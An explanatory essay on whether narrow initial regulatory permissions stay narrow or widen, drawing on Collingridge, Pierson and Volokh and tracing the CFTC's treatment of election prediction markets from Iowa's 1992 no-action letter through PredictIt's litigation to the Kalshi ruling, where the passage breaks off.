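# Whether Narrow First Permissions for Risky Technologies Stay Narrow or Widen

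## What a narrow first permission is, and how it can change

Regulators often have to decide whether to allow a product, such as a new kind of financial contract, a drug for a cancer with no good treatment, or a powerful AI system, before anyone knows how much harm it will do. Much of the evidence they need comes only from people using the product. Refusing it prevents the harm but leaves regulators without that evidence, while allowing it without limits provides plenty of evidence but can injure customers or patients. Many regulators therefore allow limited use, watch what happens, and decide later whether to allow more.

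A narrow first permission is an allowance, in law or in practice, that comes before full approval and restricts who may use the product, for what, how much, for how long, or on what evidence. It limits the harm from a mistake because the product reaches few people, lets the regulator learn something, and gives the applicant an answer sooner than a full review would. It is also easier to agree on, since a skeptical official can reason that nothing permanent has happened, though this may be wrong. Some first permissions have kept their original limits for decades, while others have led within a few years to products that the same regulator had refused.

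The cases come from four fields. An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who pays 40 cents for a one-dollar contract on a candidate's victory gains 60 cents if the candidate wins and loses 40 cents otherwise. The buyer breaks even on average if the chance of victory is 40 percent, so people read the price as a rough probability. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these contracts. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised test of a new product, usually a financial one, with real customers, under limits and for a fixed time. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug in the United States based on a measure reasonably likely to predict benefit, such as the shrinking of a tumor, and requires the company to confirm the benefit afterward. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI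 models of its time. Its developer may give it to a small group of vetted users before offering it to everyone, in which case a private company sets the first limits.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known description of the regulator's problem. He argued that people can still control a technology in its early stages but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law professor Edward Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that, in the meantime, people and institutions adjust their behavior around the product, and groups form that have an interest in its survival.

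Collingridge also proposed remedies, which later writers cite less often. He wanted decision makers to consider the control cost, meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken, and to prefer options with low fixed costs when nobody can estimate it in advance. He favored technologies in which mistakes come to light quickly and make little difference to the final result. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, even if that meant losing economies of scale, and thought society should avoid decisions it cannot make in increments. A small first permission fits this advice closely because it produces knowledge early, while few people depend on the product, and keeps the control cost down.

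A weakness of this advice, though, is that small changes can have large cumulative effects, as held by Charles Lindblom, the political scientist from whom Collingridge drew his incrementalism. A regulator might take five steps, each easy to reverse when it was taken, and end up with a commitment that no one would have approved all at once. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never said how to decide who counts as an affected party, or how such people could gain influence over better-placed interests.

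Parson thinks the dilemma is real but that its strongest version, in which control always fails, is plainly false. He uses cars to illustrate a common pattern: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and only then clean them up. Control caught up where the harm worked through familiar physical processes, even if the technology was new. It also worked in civil aviation and nuclear power, where a limited number of competent organizations could build caution into equipment and routine. It has worked less well where the harm depends on how people choose to use a general capability, and Parson counts artificial intelligence among the technologies too diffuse to regulate neatly. He concludes that controls adopted under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten as well as loosen. Many first permissions have a clear procedure for loosening and a much vaguer one for tightening.

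### Five dimensions and four outcomes

A permission can most obviously be narrow in its users. For example, an election market may admit only a set number of traders. A limit on uses allows the product only for some purposes, as when a company may market a drug for one cancer but not another. A limit on amount caps money or volume, such as the most that one customer may stake. A limit on duration ends the permission on a set date unless somebody renews it.

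The standard of evidence works differently from the other four. A drug with accelerated approval may reach as many patients as any other drug with the same use. But its approval rests on narrower evidence and is provisional, because the company has not yet shown the clinical benefit that regular approval normally requires.

A first permission can be frozen, widened, narrowed or ended over time. It is frozen if its limits stay where they started, widened if the holder may do more than before or holds the same permission on a firmer basis, narrowed if the holder may do less, and ended if it lapses or is withdrawn. The outcome can differ by dimension. For example, a company may win approval for a second use of its drug while the evidence for the first remains provisional.

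Whether a permission ends, stays the same or widens depends a good deal on what happens when nobody acts. A sandbox test with an end date expires. A capped permission with no end date stays as it is. If the holder can add products by notifying the regulator, the permission widens unless the regulator objects. Busy agencies leave many things undone, so this default may matter more than the wording of the limits.

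People use "lock-in" for two different failures. In the first, the limits never lift, even after years of good results, because no one has the duty or the incentive to revisit a cap that somebody chose as a guess. In the second, a widened permission can't be reversed, even if later evidence counts against it. The remedies conflict, because making limits easier to widen fixes the first failure but makes the second more likely.

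People can also confuse two kinds of widening. One holder's permission may grow, as when a firm leaves a sandbox with a full license. A whole pathway may also grow, so that many applicants can obtain what only one could before, or can obtain it on easier terms. Either can happen without the other. A university's small election market can keep its old stake limit while a licensed exchange offers election contracts with far higher limits. The university's permission has then stayed the same, although permission for election betting as a whole has widened.

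### Path dependence

Path dependence means that earlier decisions make some later decisions easier or more likely than others. Social scientists often use the phrase to mean little more than that history matters. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses it more strictly, for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step the same way more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder. Economists call this increasing returns.

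He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same color, and repeats until the urn is full. Red and black are equally likely on the first draw. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red rises from one half to two thirds. After a hundred draws, one more ball shifts the proportions by less than a percentage point. The proportions eventually settle, but no one can predict where, and the early draws affect the result most. If permissions work the same way, a limit chosen casually in the first year could matter more than a careful review in the tenth.

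Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who developed them for technologies, and all four have counterparts in licensing. Set-up costs are large, so a firm that has built a compliance department for one kind of license wants to keep using it. Firms and officials learn by doing. Coordination makes a permission more valuable as brokers, insurers and customers adapt to it. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling, because investors who expect a permission to widen put money into it, and their investment becomes a reason to widen it.

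Politics, he argues, is especially prone to such processes. Groups are hard to organize and tend to persist once organized. Rules bind people who would rather leave, and those in authority can rewrite the rules in their own favor. Results are also hard to read, because politics has nothing like prices to show that a policy is failing. Correction is harder than in a market because agencies seldom face competitors, and the people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind their successors. Politicians also think in electoral terms, and those in office bear the burden of switching while the benefits usually go to others.

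The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that costly, avoidable path dependence should be rare, because investors who can see a better long-run option will pay to reach it. Pierson accepts that this argument has force for products but thinks it has much less for institutions, because no one can patent a good rule or raise venture capital for it. He also does not claim that paths are permanent. A government can sometimes order everyone to change at once, as Britain did with the metric system, though he regards that as a case with low switching costs.

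On this account, a narrow first permission could either freeze or widen. Increasing returns could build up around its limits as officials and permission holders arrange their work to suit them, and the permission would freeze. It would widen if the returns built up around the product, with its customers and investors, which is equally possible. Predicting the outcome requires identifying what specifically reinforces what.

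### Five mechanisms and the direction each should push

Reliance means the investments and habits that people build on a permission. It should make the permission much harder to narrow or end. Pierson dislikes the usual term "sunk costs" because economists use it for money that should no longer affect a choice, whereas these commitments keep yielding benefits that a reversal would destroy. Reliance should also make widening more likely, since some of the investment needed for the second step was already made for the first, but this effect should be weaker.

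In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) uses an invented vote on police cameras to show how a narrow permission can widen. One fifth of voters want no cameras, one fifth want cameras without face recognition, and three fifths want cameras with it. Three in ten of those who want cameras, however, oppose buying them because of the price. If a change needs 55 percent to pass, cameras with face recognition fail with 42 percent, but plain cameras pass with 56 percent. Once the city has bought the cameras, the objection about price disappears and face recognition passes with 60 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. By voting for plain cameras, the voters who wanted only those helped bring about the result they liked least.

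Incumbents defending their position want different things depending on whether they hold the permission. The holder is likely to resist any narrowing, press for higher limits for itself, and oppose opening the pathway to newcomers, because the old restrictions help keep them out. Established firms without the permission, such as casinos competing with event contracts or banks competing with a sandbox company, are likely to want it frozen or ended. Pressure from incumbents will therefore probably widen the holder's permission and help keep the pathway closed to newcomers, unless the firms without the permission are stronger.

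Legal precedent probably tends to widen the pathway. A decision to allow one product needs a reason, and that reason usually covers other products too. Volokh notes that a court can always write a narrower reason, but that later judges may find the distinction unpersuasive and feel bound to treat like cases alike. His analysis concerns legislatures and courts, and he says only that much of it may carry over to agencies. An agency's refusal can also serve as a precedent, in which case it helps keep the pathway narrow.

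In principle, evidence from a permission can support either widening or narrowing it. Volokh describes the favorable case, in which a modest version has early trouble, officials fix it, and voters become more confident about a larger one. But small trials are poor at finding rare harms. If a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90 percent chance of showing no such injury. A clean record at small scale therefore encourages widening more than it should. Parson reports a related argument about fisheries by the ecologist Donald Ludwig and his colleagues, who say political pressure tends to favor optimistic readings of uncertain evidence. The balance may shift at larger scale. In Parson's history of pollution control, advocates of regulation often lost at first and won later, once the harm had grown too big to dispute. Evidence will therefore probably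 favor widening while a permission is small and narrowing, if at all, after it has grown. If nobody has a duty to collect evidence, the permission will probably stay as it is.

Rivals who demand the same terms should push the pathway wider but do little for the original holder, who loses an advantage. Volokh shows how such a demand can succeed even when most people see a sound distinction between the cases. In his example, a state considers school vouchers, and any change again needs 55 percent support. Vouchers for all private schools get only 50 percent, but vouchers for secular schools alone get 60 percent and pass. Some voters who opposed vouchers dislike unequal treatment even more, so they then join those who wanted the full program, and religious schools are included with 60 percent support. Abolishing the vouchers would also have made treatment equal, but on the same figures only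 40 percent would prefer that to the secular program.

Volokh acknowledges that a first step can also make a larger one less likely, and that fear of the larger step can stop people from taking a first step they think worthwhile. He suggests easing that fear with a barrier that doubters trust, such as a constitutional right that rules out the extreme result. A regulator could try something similar with a cap that only a legislature may lift. Skeptics might then accept the first permission more readily, but the cap could stay in place long after the evidence has stopped supporting it.

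## Iowa and PredictIt: election markets allowed on condition that they stay small

The University of Iowa holds the oldest CFTC permission for an election market. In 1988, polls failed to predict Jesse Jackson's win in the Michigan Democratic caucus. According to the gambling news site InGame, three Iowa professors, Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann, decided at a bar that a market with real money could do better. They opened one later that year, and it became the Iowa Electronic Markets. By the end of 1991 they had run nine markets, on elections in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Turkey.

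### Iowa's two letters

Until then the American markets had operated only inside Iowa, where the state attorney general's office had assured the professors that they broke no state law. For the 1992 presidential election, the professors wanted to admit traders nationwide through about 20 universities. Federal law requires futures to trade on a CFTC-licensed exchange, and they worried that their contracts might count as futures. Neumann wrote to the agency's chair in December 1991. Two months later, CFTC staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement.

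The staff took the limits from the professors' own description of the market and made their answer subject to it. Neumann had told them that fewer than 1,000 people would trade, nobody could invest more than $500, the four professors in charge would receive no pay, and they would not advertise. Earlier markets at Iowa had drawn about 200 traders, and most people invested $25 or less, so the caps left plenty of room. But the cap on traders was only a forecast of turnout. Nothing in the letter suggests that anyone had worked out how large such a market could grow before it became harmful.

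The first letter covered only the 1992 presidential election and the Democratic nomination. A second letter, dated June 18, 1993, replaced it and allowed contracts on elections in general, economic indicators and some exchange rates. It permitted up to 2,000 traders for an election and 1,000 for an economic indicator, and kept the $500 limit. The university had also brought up contracts on companies' earnings per share, which CFTC staff referred to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The university did not ask for the letter to cover its contracts on stock returns.

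Iowa's permission widened in both uses and duration within 16 months and has not changed since. The 1993 letter was still the basis of the market in 2026, when the CFTC described it in a proposed rule. By 2014, inflation had cut the value of the unchanged $500 stake limit by around two fifths, as it took about $845 to buy what $500 had bought in 1992.

### What a no-action letter gives its holder

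A no-action letter is a statement by agency staff that they will not recommend enforcement if the holder keeps to stated conditions. Under the CFTC's current rule, eCFR's *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, an applicant describes a proposed activity, certifies the facts, names the legal provision the activity would otherwise break, and lists earlier letters on similar matters along with their conditions. Staff need not answer, and their silence does not count as approval. If they agree, only the applicant may rely on the answer.

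A no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, so the five-member Commission could in principle still bring a case. In both the 1992 letter and the later ones, staff declined to give any view on state law, and the Iowa letters did not settle whether federal law covered the contracts. The same rule also provides for exemptive letters, which do bind the Commission, but staff can issue them only where the Commission has delegated that power. The CFTC's *Advisory* on the rule adds that its definitions apply only to letters issued from January 11, 1999, so Iowa's rights depend on the wording of its own letters. The 1992 letter also stated that it gave only the division's view.

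None of this gives the holder a way to earn a larger permission. There is no review date, no measure of success that would justify higher limits, and no duty on staff to look at the results, so the limits stay where they are if nobody acts. The holder may even lose its protection if the facts change, and in 1992 staff asked Neumann to notify them immediately if the market changed in any way. A holder who wants more can send a new request, which staff may ignore, or apply to become a licensed exchange and take on all the duties the letter let it avoid.

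Each applicant must also report the conditions of earlier letters, so the first holder's limits become the starting point for the next applicant, who has to justify any departure from them. PredictIt's application, discussed below, is an example of this small-scale path dependence.

### The 2008 consultation

The CFTC once considered replacing individual letters with a general policy. Its staff had received many requests about event contracts since 2005, and in May 2008 the agency asked for public comment in its *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts*. Congress had justified federal regulation of futures by their use in setting prices for trade and in hedging, where a business offsets a risk it already carries. A contract on a candidate's share of the vote did not obviously serve either purpose. The first of the release's 24 questions was therefore what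 public interest there was in contracts traded mainly to gather information.

The CFTC also asked whether academic markets, companies' internal markets, or markets with very low stakes should have lighter rules than ordinary exchanges. It asked whether staff letters like Iowa's were a good way to provide certainty, and what would be gained or lost by letting other markets operate under similar conditions. It also pointed out that it could exempt a whole class of contracts without first deciding whether the law covered them, so it already had the legal means to offer other markets a permission like Iowa's.

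The CFTC's release drew 31 comments. One joint comment, reproduced on the economics blog Knowledge Problem (*Prediction Market Petitioners Urge CFTC to "First, Do No Harm"*), asked the agency to at least make Iowa's status more general. John Delaney, chief executive of the Irish betting exchange Intrade, welcomed the release and wrote that his company had listed 211,607 event markets (Midas Oracle, *What InTrade CEO John Delaney told the CFTC about event markets*). The same year, 22 researchers, including all three of Iowa's founders, asked Congress and the CFTC for clearer rules and suggested an annual limit of $2,000 per person.

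The CFTC took no further action on the release, as it acknowledges in a footnote to *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the proposed rule mentioned above. That document's history of the agency's dealings with prediction markets includes no rule for small research markets. The comments mostly show what people already in the field wanted, and they could not show whether a wider pathway would have been safe. But the agency did not reject the idea on those or any other grounds. It left the question open, which had much the same effect as a refusal on anyone hoping to run a market like Iowa's.

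### PredictIt's letter

On August 26, 2014, Victoria University of Wellington (2014), in New Zealand, asked CFTC staff for a letter modeled on Iowa's. It went through Iowa's limits one at a time and argued for loosening them. It said that no study showed the cap on traders made Iowa's forecasts more accurate, and that a market with few participants gives each of them too much influence over the price. It asked for a cap of 5,000 traders per contract, open access for people outside universities, and permission to advertise a little. It also proposed a stake limit of $850, which was Iowa's $500 adjusted for inflation and rounded up.

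CFTC staff agreed on October 29, nine weeks later (CFTC, 2014). The letter described contracts on presidential and vice-presidential nominations, presidential elections, control of Congress, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Only people at participating universities could trade the interest-rate contracts.

Two years earlier the Commission had refused election contracts proposed by Nadex, a licensed exchange, so staff had to explain why they were treating the university differently. They wrote that the university did not claim its contracts were useful for hedging, that it would not make a profit, and that its low caps kept the market too small to threaten the integrity of elections as Nadex's contracts might. The low caps were therefore both a precaution and part of the legal argument for allowing the market, so raising them later would weaken that argument.

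The market opened within days as PredictIt. In *Innovative Political Prediction Market Launches Today* (2014), PredictIt described the Washington company Aristotle as providing support, such as checking traders' age and identity. Aristotle's role later became the main point of dispute.

### The attempt to end it

In June 2022 CFTC staff told the university's representatives that they intended to withdraw the letter. They formally withdrew it on August 4 (CFTC 2022), listing nine conditions and explaining in one sentence that the university had not complied with the letter's terms. They did not identify which terms. PredictIt could list no new contracts and had until February 15, 2023 to close the existing ones.

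Aristotle, several traders and several academics sued in federal court in Texas in September 2022, without the university. Three months later, the trial judge had not ruled on their request for an injunction, so they went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The appeals court blocked the closure on January 26, 2023, 20 days before the deadline.

In March 2023, CFTC staff replaced the withdrawal with a longer letter that gave reasons (CFTC 2023). They wrote that Aristotle, a for-profit company, was running the market and that a university subsidiary was receiving money from it. Aristotle charged 10 percent of traders' profits and 5 percent of withdrawals, which looked like far more than a small nonprofit market would need. PredictIt had also listed contracts on subjects well outside the 2014 letter, including the number of Ebola cases in the United States, the Nobel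 Peace Prize and Donald Trump's tweets. Staff complained that a market they had meant to leave unregulated had taken up a good deal of their time. The university disputed the withdrawal in April, stressing that the 2014 letter had recorded its statements as intentions or proposals.

The evidence for some of these breaches looks strong. PredictIt listed the fees on its own website, and a contract on Ebola is clearly different from one on control of Congress. The university had a better case on the range of political contracts, because its 2014 request had reserved the option of adding contracts on other "significant Political Events", although the staff's letter did not repeat those words.

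The appeals court ruled two to one on July 21, 2023. Judge Duncan (2023), in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, wrote that the letter was a license under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, because the act defines a license to include any "form of permission". The CFTC had argued that the letter decided nothing because it bound only one division, and that PredictIt was "free to continue unabated with or without any staff no-action relief". Duncan replied that the agency's own rule says the holder may rely on the letter. The court found the withdrawal probably unlawful because staff had given no reasons and had not considered milder steps, such as letting existing contracts run to their end, despite the "serious reliance interests" that years of operation had created. It also found that staff had to give the university a chance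 to correct its breaches.

The ruling was preliminary, and its legal basis is open to doubt. Judge James Ho, who voted with Duncan, acknowledged that no other federal appeals court had treated a no-action letter or its withdrawal as a final decision that people could challenge in court, and that some had held the opposite. Judge James Graves dissented on that point. Still, the injunction protected PredictIt until 60 days after a final judgment, and the case continued for two more years.

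The CFTC had warned the court that agencies would stop issuing informal letters if withdrawing one could lead to full litigation. That could well happen where staff are already hesitant, since a permission they cannot easily take back is a bigger commitment than it looks. It does not seem to have happened at the CFTC so far. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Spares Polymarket, Gemini, Aristotle and MIAXdx From Swap Reporting Rules* reports that staff gave four prediction-market platforms no-action letters on data reporting in December 2025, but by then the agency had new leadership that was friendlier to these markets.

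### The 2025 amendment and what PredictIt may do now

On July 14, 2025, CFTC staff amended the 2014 letter. On July 22 the trial court entered final judgment for PredictIt and declared the attempted closure invalid. PredictIt (2025) announced the amendment and the judgment as two parts of one resolution, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested trial would have ended.

The amendment moved the permission to a new American nonprofit, the Prediction Market Research Consortium, whose board of academics chooses the contracts. It removed the cap on traders and tied the stake limit to the legal limit on an individual's contribution to a candidate, which was then $3,500 and is adjusted every two years. The new stake limit was about four times the old one, a far larger increase than inflation would justify, and it can now keep pace with prices without a new letter.

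| Letter | Traders | Most that one person may invest | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 1992 | Fewer than 1,000 | $500 | 1992 presidential election and Democratic nomination |
| Iowa, 1993 | 2,000 per election, 1,000 per economic indicator | $500 per market | Elections, economic indicators, some exchange rates |
| PredictIt, 2014 | 5,000 per contract | $850 per contract | Presidential races, control of Congress, interest-rate decisions |
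| PredictIt, 2025 | No limit | $3,500 per contract, adjusted every two years | Political events except war, terrorism and assassination; interest-rate decisions |

Several things that staff had treated as breaches in 2023 became acceptable. The consortium may pay its board members and hire for-profit companies, including Aristotle, to run the market. Staff presented the new list of subjects as a clarification. It covers court decisions outside criminal cases, international agreements, and declarations by international agencies, so it appears to allow earlier contracts on same-sex marriage, the Iran nuclear deal and the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic. Contracts on Ebola counts and criminal charges against politicians still seem to be excluded.

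PredictIt still operates without a license, under a staff letter that the consortium cannot transfer. Aristotle, meanwhile, obtained a broader permission in September 2025, when the CFTC licensed its exchange. Licensed exchanges can generally list new contracts by certifying that they are lawful.

### Why the limits lasted, and why the permission did too

The form of the letter clearly contributed to the freeze, because it tied the permission to one holder and left it unchanged by default. The agency's inaction also contributed, most plainly after 2008, when it had a proposal for a general pathway and did not pursue it.

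It is harder to judge how much the holder's motives matter. Iowa's operators could not earn anything from growth, and the CFTC's *No-Action Letters Concerning the University of Iowa's Iowa Electronic Markets* (2005), an index of the correspondence, lists only two requests, both made by March 1993. This suggests that nobody pressed for more, though the founders supported a higher general limit in 2008. At PredictIt, Aristotle was collecting fees, and it joined the university behind the market in asking for higher limits before the 2025 amendment granted them. This fits the expectation that a permission widens when people have built a business around it, but the comparison covers only two markets, and other things had changed by 2025. Licensed exchanges were already offering election contracts with much larger stakes, and the CFTC's new leadership had dropped its appeal in a case about them.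 Staff may have seen little point in keeping one academic market small.

PredictIt's permission was also less fixed than its letter suggests. The stake limit stayed at $850 for almost 11 years, but the range of contracts began to grow within weeks, without anyone's approval. CFTC staff objected repeatedly but took no formal step until 2022. By then, traders held open positions, researchers were using the data, and Aristotle had a business to protect. Outsiders who had relied on the market saved the letter in court, even though the CFTC's rule allowed only the university to rely on the letter.

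Staff granted the permission in nine weeks but failed to withdraw it in almost three years, partly because of their own mistakes. A reasoned notice that gave the university time to correct its breaches and let existing contracts expire would have answered most of the court's objections. An early, specific warning about the Ebola contracts would have affected far fewer people than closure. The letter set out no procedure for narrowing the permission in steps, but staff had kept a general right to modify or restrict it, and they tried to close the market without using that right first.

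### Whether the research record counted

These markets were allowed because they were expected to produce knowledge, and Iowa's did. InGame cites a 2008 study that compared Iowa's prices with nearly 1,000 polls from five presidential elections and found the market closer to the result about 74 percent of the time. The CFTC acknowledged in its 2008 release that some of Iowa's contracts had arguably predicted better than professional pollsters. Victoria University cited Iowa's record in its 2014 request, and CFTC staff accepted greater accuracy as a reason for looser limits, though their reply did not discuss Iowa's results.

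Beyond that, there is no evidence that the research influenced a decision to widen or narrow a permission. When CFTC staff removed PredictIt's cap on traders in 2025, they relied on a statement by the market's lawyer that academics believed the cap distorted prices by keeping newcomers out of popular contracts. The CFTC's 2026 proposal supports its explanation of why event contracts are useful with a Federal Reserve study of prices on Kalshi, a licensed exchange, and a 2012 paper on economic forecasting. Iowa and PredictIt appear later, in a history of staff letters.

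The record was also unsuited to deciding how large a market could safely become, because it concerned the accuracy of forecasts, while the worries about bigger markets were manipulation, harm to elections and losses by ordinary traders. The 2014 letter did not require the university to report on any of these. Even if it had, a market with an $850 limit could have revealed little about what people would do with much larger sums at stake.

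## Election contracts on licensed exchanges: from refusal to a court ruling

A CFTC staff letter covers one market and the contracts its operator described. The CFTC's full license, which the law calls designation as a contract market, lets an exchange serve the general public and doesn't limit it to a list of products. Since 2000, a licensed exchange has been able to add almost any contract it is willing to certify as lawful. A licensed exchange listed election contracts this way in 2024, after the CFTC had refused nearly the same product twice.

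### The reform of 2000

From 1974 to 2000, an exchange needed a separate designation for every futures contract it listed. To get one, it had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took this to include an "economic purpose" test, which required the exchange to show that businesses could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or as a price reference on more than an occasional basis.

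In its 2026 proposal, the CFTC wrote that it had never prohibited a futures contract for lack of an economic purpose, and that it had approved contracts on consumer prices, catastrophe insurance and temperatures in Atlanta while the economic purpose test applied. This record leaves out any contracts that exchanges didn't propose because they expected a refusal. In 1982, some exchanges wanted Congress to repeal or amend the test, and one executive complained that the approval process was slow and expensive.

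The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 replaced this system with self-certification. An exchange files a statement that a new contract complies with the law and the CFTC's rules, and it can list the contract the next business day. The exchange may still ask for approval first, and the CFTC must approve the contract unless it finds a violation.

Before 2000, an exchange had to make a case for a contract before listing it, but since then a contract trades unless the CFTC makes a case against it. The agency has about one business day to act before trading starts. Its general powers to intervene are limited. It can suspend a listing while it accuses the exchange of false certification or seeks to change the contract's terms, and it can bring an enforcement case if, for example, the contract is easy to manipulate.

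When the CFTC licensed HedgeStreet in February 2004, the first time it had licensed a prediction market, it was in effect also admitting contracts that nobody had yet designed. For years the license looked narrow only because exchanges made little use of this freedom. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026), they listed an average of about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, then 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025.

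### The box-office contracts of 2010

In March 2010 Media Derivatives, a licensed exchange, asked the CFTC to approve contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*, although it could have certified them itself. After film studios commented, the CFTC considered whether the contracts would help anyone manage risk, which the law no longer required it to do. It found that they would, because film companies' profits depend directly on ticket sales. The exchange's rules also barred studio employees who compiled the revenue figures from trading. The CFTC approved the contracts on June 14, and two weeks later it approved another exchange's contract on *The Expendables*.

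A House subcommittee had held a hearing on the contracts even before the approval. In July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The Act removed box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity, which otherwise excludes only onions, and the contracts never traded.

The permission ended about a month after the CFTC granted it, and the ban closed the pathway to every exchange. Evidence played little part. The agency had found the contracts useful and hard to manipulate, and Congress banned them before anyone could learn whether that was right. But ending the permission this early caused about as little loss as possible, because no trader held a position and the exchanges lost only what they had spent on preparation. PredictIt, by contrast, had almost eight years of customers and data when CFTC staff tried to close it.

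### The 2010 provision and the 2011 rule

The Dodd-Frank Act also gave the CFTC a new power over event contracts, which lawyers call the special rule. The agency may prohibit event contracts that it finds are contrary to the public interest and "involve" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, or a similar activity that the agency has designated by regulation. Congress had repealed a general public-interest test ten years earlier. It restored the test for this short list of subjects, but this time the agency had to prove the harm.

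Elections are not on the list. The only discussion of the provision in its legislative history is a short exchange on the Senate floor. Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said there that it would "prevent gambling through futures markets". Her examples were the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament.

The CFTC implemented the provision in July 2011 with Rule 40.11, under which an exchange "shall not list" a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of the named activities. This reads like an outright ban without a public-interest finding, though the agency now holds that such a ban would violate the statute and that it has always made the finding. If a new contract may fall under the rule, the CFTC can open a 90-day review. It must then ask the exchange to hold off trading, and it must approve or refuse the contract within that time unless the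 exchange agrees to an extension.

While the CFTC was writing the rule, a commenter asked it to define "gaming". The agency agreed that a definition would help and said it might write one later. It had not done so when it refused election contracts in 2012 and again in 2023. It also never used its power to add similar activities to the list, which was the most direct way to include elections.

### Two refusals

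Nadex, a licensed exchange, certified a set of election contracts on December 19, 2011. Four were on which party would hold the House or the Senate, and ten were on individual presidential candidates. The CFTC (2012) opened a review on January 3 and prohibited the contracts on April 2.

The commissioners reasoned that gaming means gambling, that state laws treat betting on elections as gambling, and that buying one of these contracts was much like placing such a bet. On the public interest, they held that Congress had meant to revive the old economic purpose test, and that the contracts failed it because nobody could predict the specific economic effects of an election well enough to hedge against them. They added that the contracts could harm the integrity of elections.

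Nadex's general counsel said the public would benefit from trading these products on a well-regulated exchange, and the company pointed out that the CFTC already allowed Iowa's market, according to Treasury & Risk's *CFTC bars election derivatives* (2012). But two days after the refusal, Nadex (2012) gave notice that it would withdraw the related rulebook changes, as the agency had asked.

Kalshi, which received its license in 2020, began more cautiously. In July 2022 it voluntarily submitted contracts on control of Congress for review, and the CFTC said it would try to decide by October 28, shortly before the midterm elections (Powell, 2022, *CFTC opens review of Kalshi political event contracts*). The CFTC did not issue an order. On June 12, 2023, Kalshi certified a revised version, which allowed the contracts to trade unless the agency stepped in. The CFTC opened a review 11 days later,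 received 1,378 comments, and prohibited the contracts on September 22.

The new contracts closely resembled Nadex's. Each paid one dollar if a named party controlled the House or the Senate and nothing otherwise. Kalshi had added a long list of people barred from trading, including candidates, members of Congress, paid campaign and party staff, employees of major polling organizations, and their families. Traders had to buy in blocks of 5,000 contracts.

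The CFTC's order, *In the Matter of the Certification by KalshiEX LLC of Derivatives Contracts*, set out the gaming argument at greater length. The commission took a definition from the federal law on internet gambling, under which a bet is a stake on "a contest of others", and reasoned that an election is such a contest. It also argued, as it had not against Nadex, that the contracts involved unlawful activity because many states prohibit betting on elections, some by statute and others through court decisions going back to 1828.

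The commissioners accepted that control of Congress affects the economy but found the effects too diffuse and uncertain for the contracts to work as hedges. For example, a company that fears a tax increase might buy a contract that pays if one party wins the Senate. The party could win and still fail to pass the tax, because the House, the president or the courts might stop it. The company would then collect money for a loss it never suffered. If the party lost and the tax passed anyway, the company would suffer the loss and collect nothing. The commissioners also thought that a contract that pays all or nothing once every two years was a poor fit for most business risks. Kalshi replied that companies and investors already try to protect themselves against changes in Congress. This is a fair point, since a hedge can be useful without being exact, but it does not show that most buyers would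 be hedging.

The argument about elections was that the contracts might give people a financial reason to vote for a candidate, reward the spread of false information, or attract traders who wanted to make a candidate look stronger than they were. The CFTC would also have to police all this. Its chairman, Rostin Behnam, said that approval would require the agency to act as "an election cop" (Cosgrove, 2023, *CFTC disapproves KalshiEX Congressional Control Contracts, sees them as 'gaming'*).

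Both sides cited the small academic markets in their arguments. In its 2022 submission, Kalshi noted that Americans had been able to trade on control of Congress for nearly a decade, referring mostly to PredictIt. The commissioners answered in a footnote that Kalshi had offered no limits comparable to those in the staff letters. The low caps that kept PredictIt small thus also helped the agency refuse a larger market.

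Two of the five commissioners had opposed even opening the review, and without a majority in favor of the review, Kalshi could have listed the contracts at once. In the September vote, one of the two, Caroline Pham, abstained because she thought the Fifth Circuit's decision on PredictIt might prevent the agency from acting. The other, Summer Mersinger, dissented. She wrote in her published statement that the agency was claiming a new power because it had been "derelict in applying the authority that Congress did give us".

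### The court ruling

Kalshi sued in November 2023. Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favor on September 6, 2024, as Bloomberg Law reported in *CFTC Order Blocking Kalshi Election Bets Overturned by Judge* (2024). She gave her reasons six days later in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024).

Cobb gave "gaming" its ordinary meaning of playing games, or playing them for stakes. Some state laws the CFTC cited define gambling as staking money on any uncertain event, but under that definition every event contract would be gaming, and a list of special subjects would be pointless. The narrower definition, a stake on a contest of others, came from a law that defines "bet or wager", and the Commodity Exchange Act uses neither word. The only other federal statute she knew of that uses "gaming" covers gambling by Native American tribes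 and applies the word to categories of games.

The harder question was what it means for a contract to "involve" an activity. The CFTC reasonably argued that the word covers more than the event that decides the payoff, including the act of trading itself, because Congress used the narrower phrase "based upon" for that event elsewhere in the same sentence. The agency added that a football match is a game but not gaming, so the gaming category would be almost empty if only the event counted.

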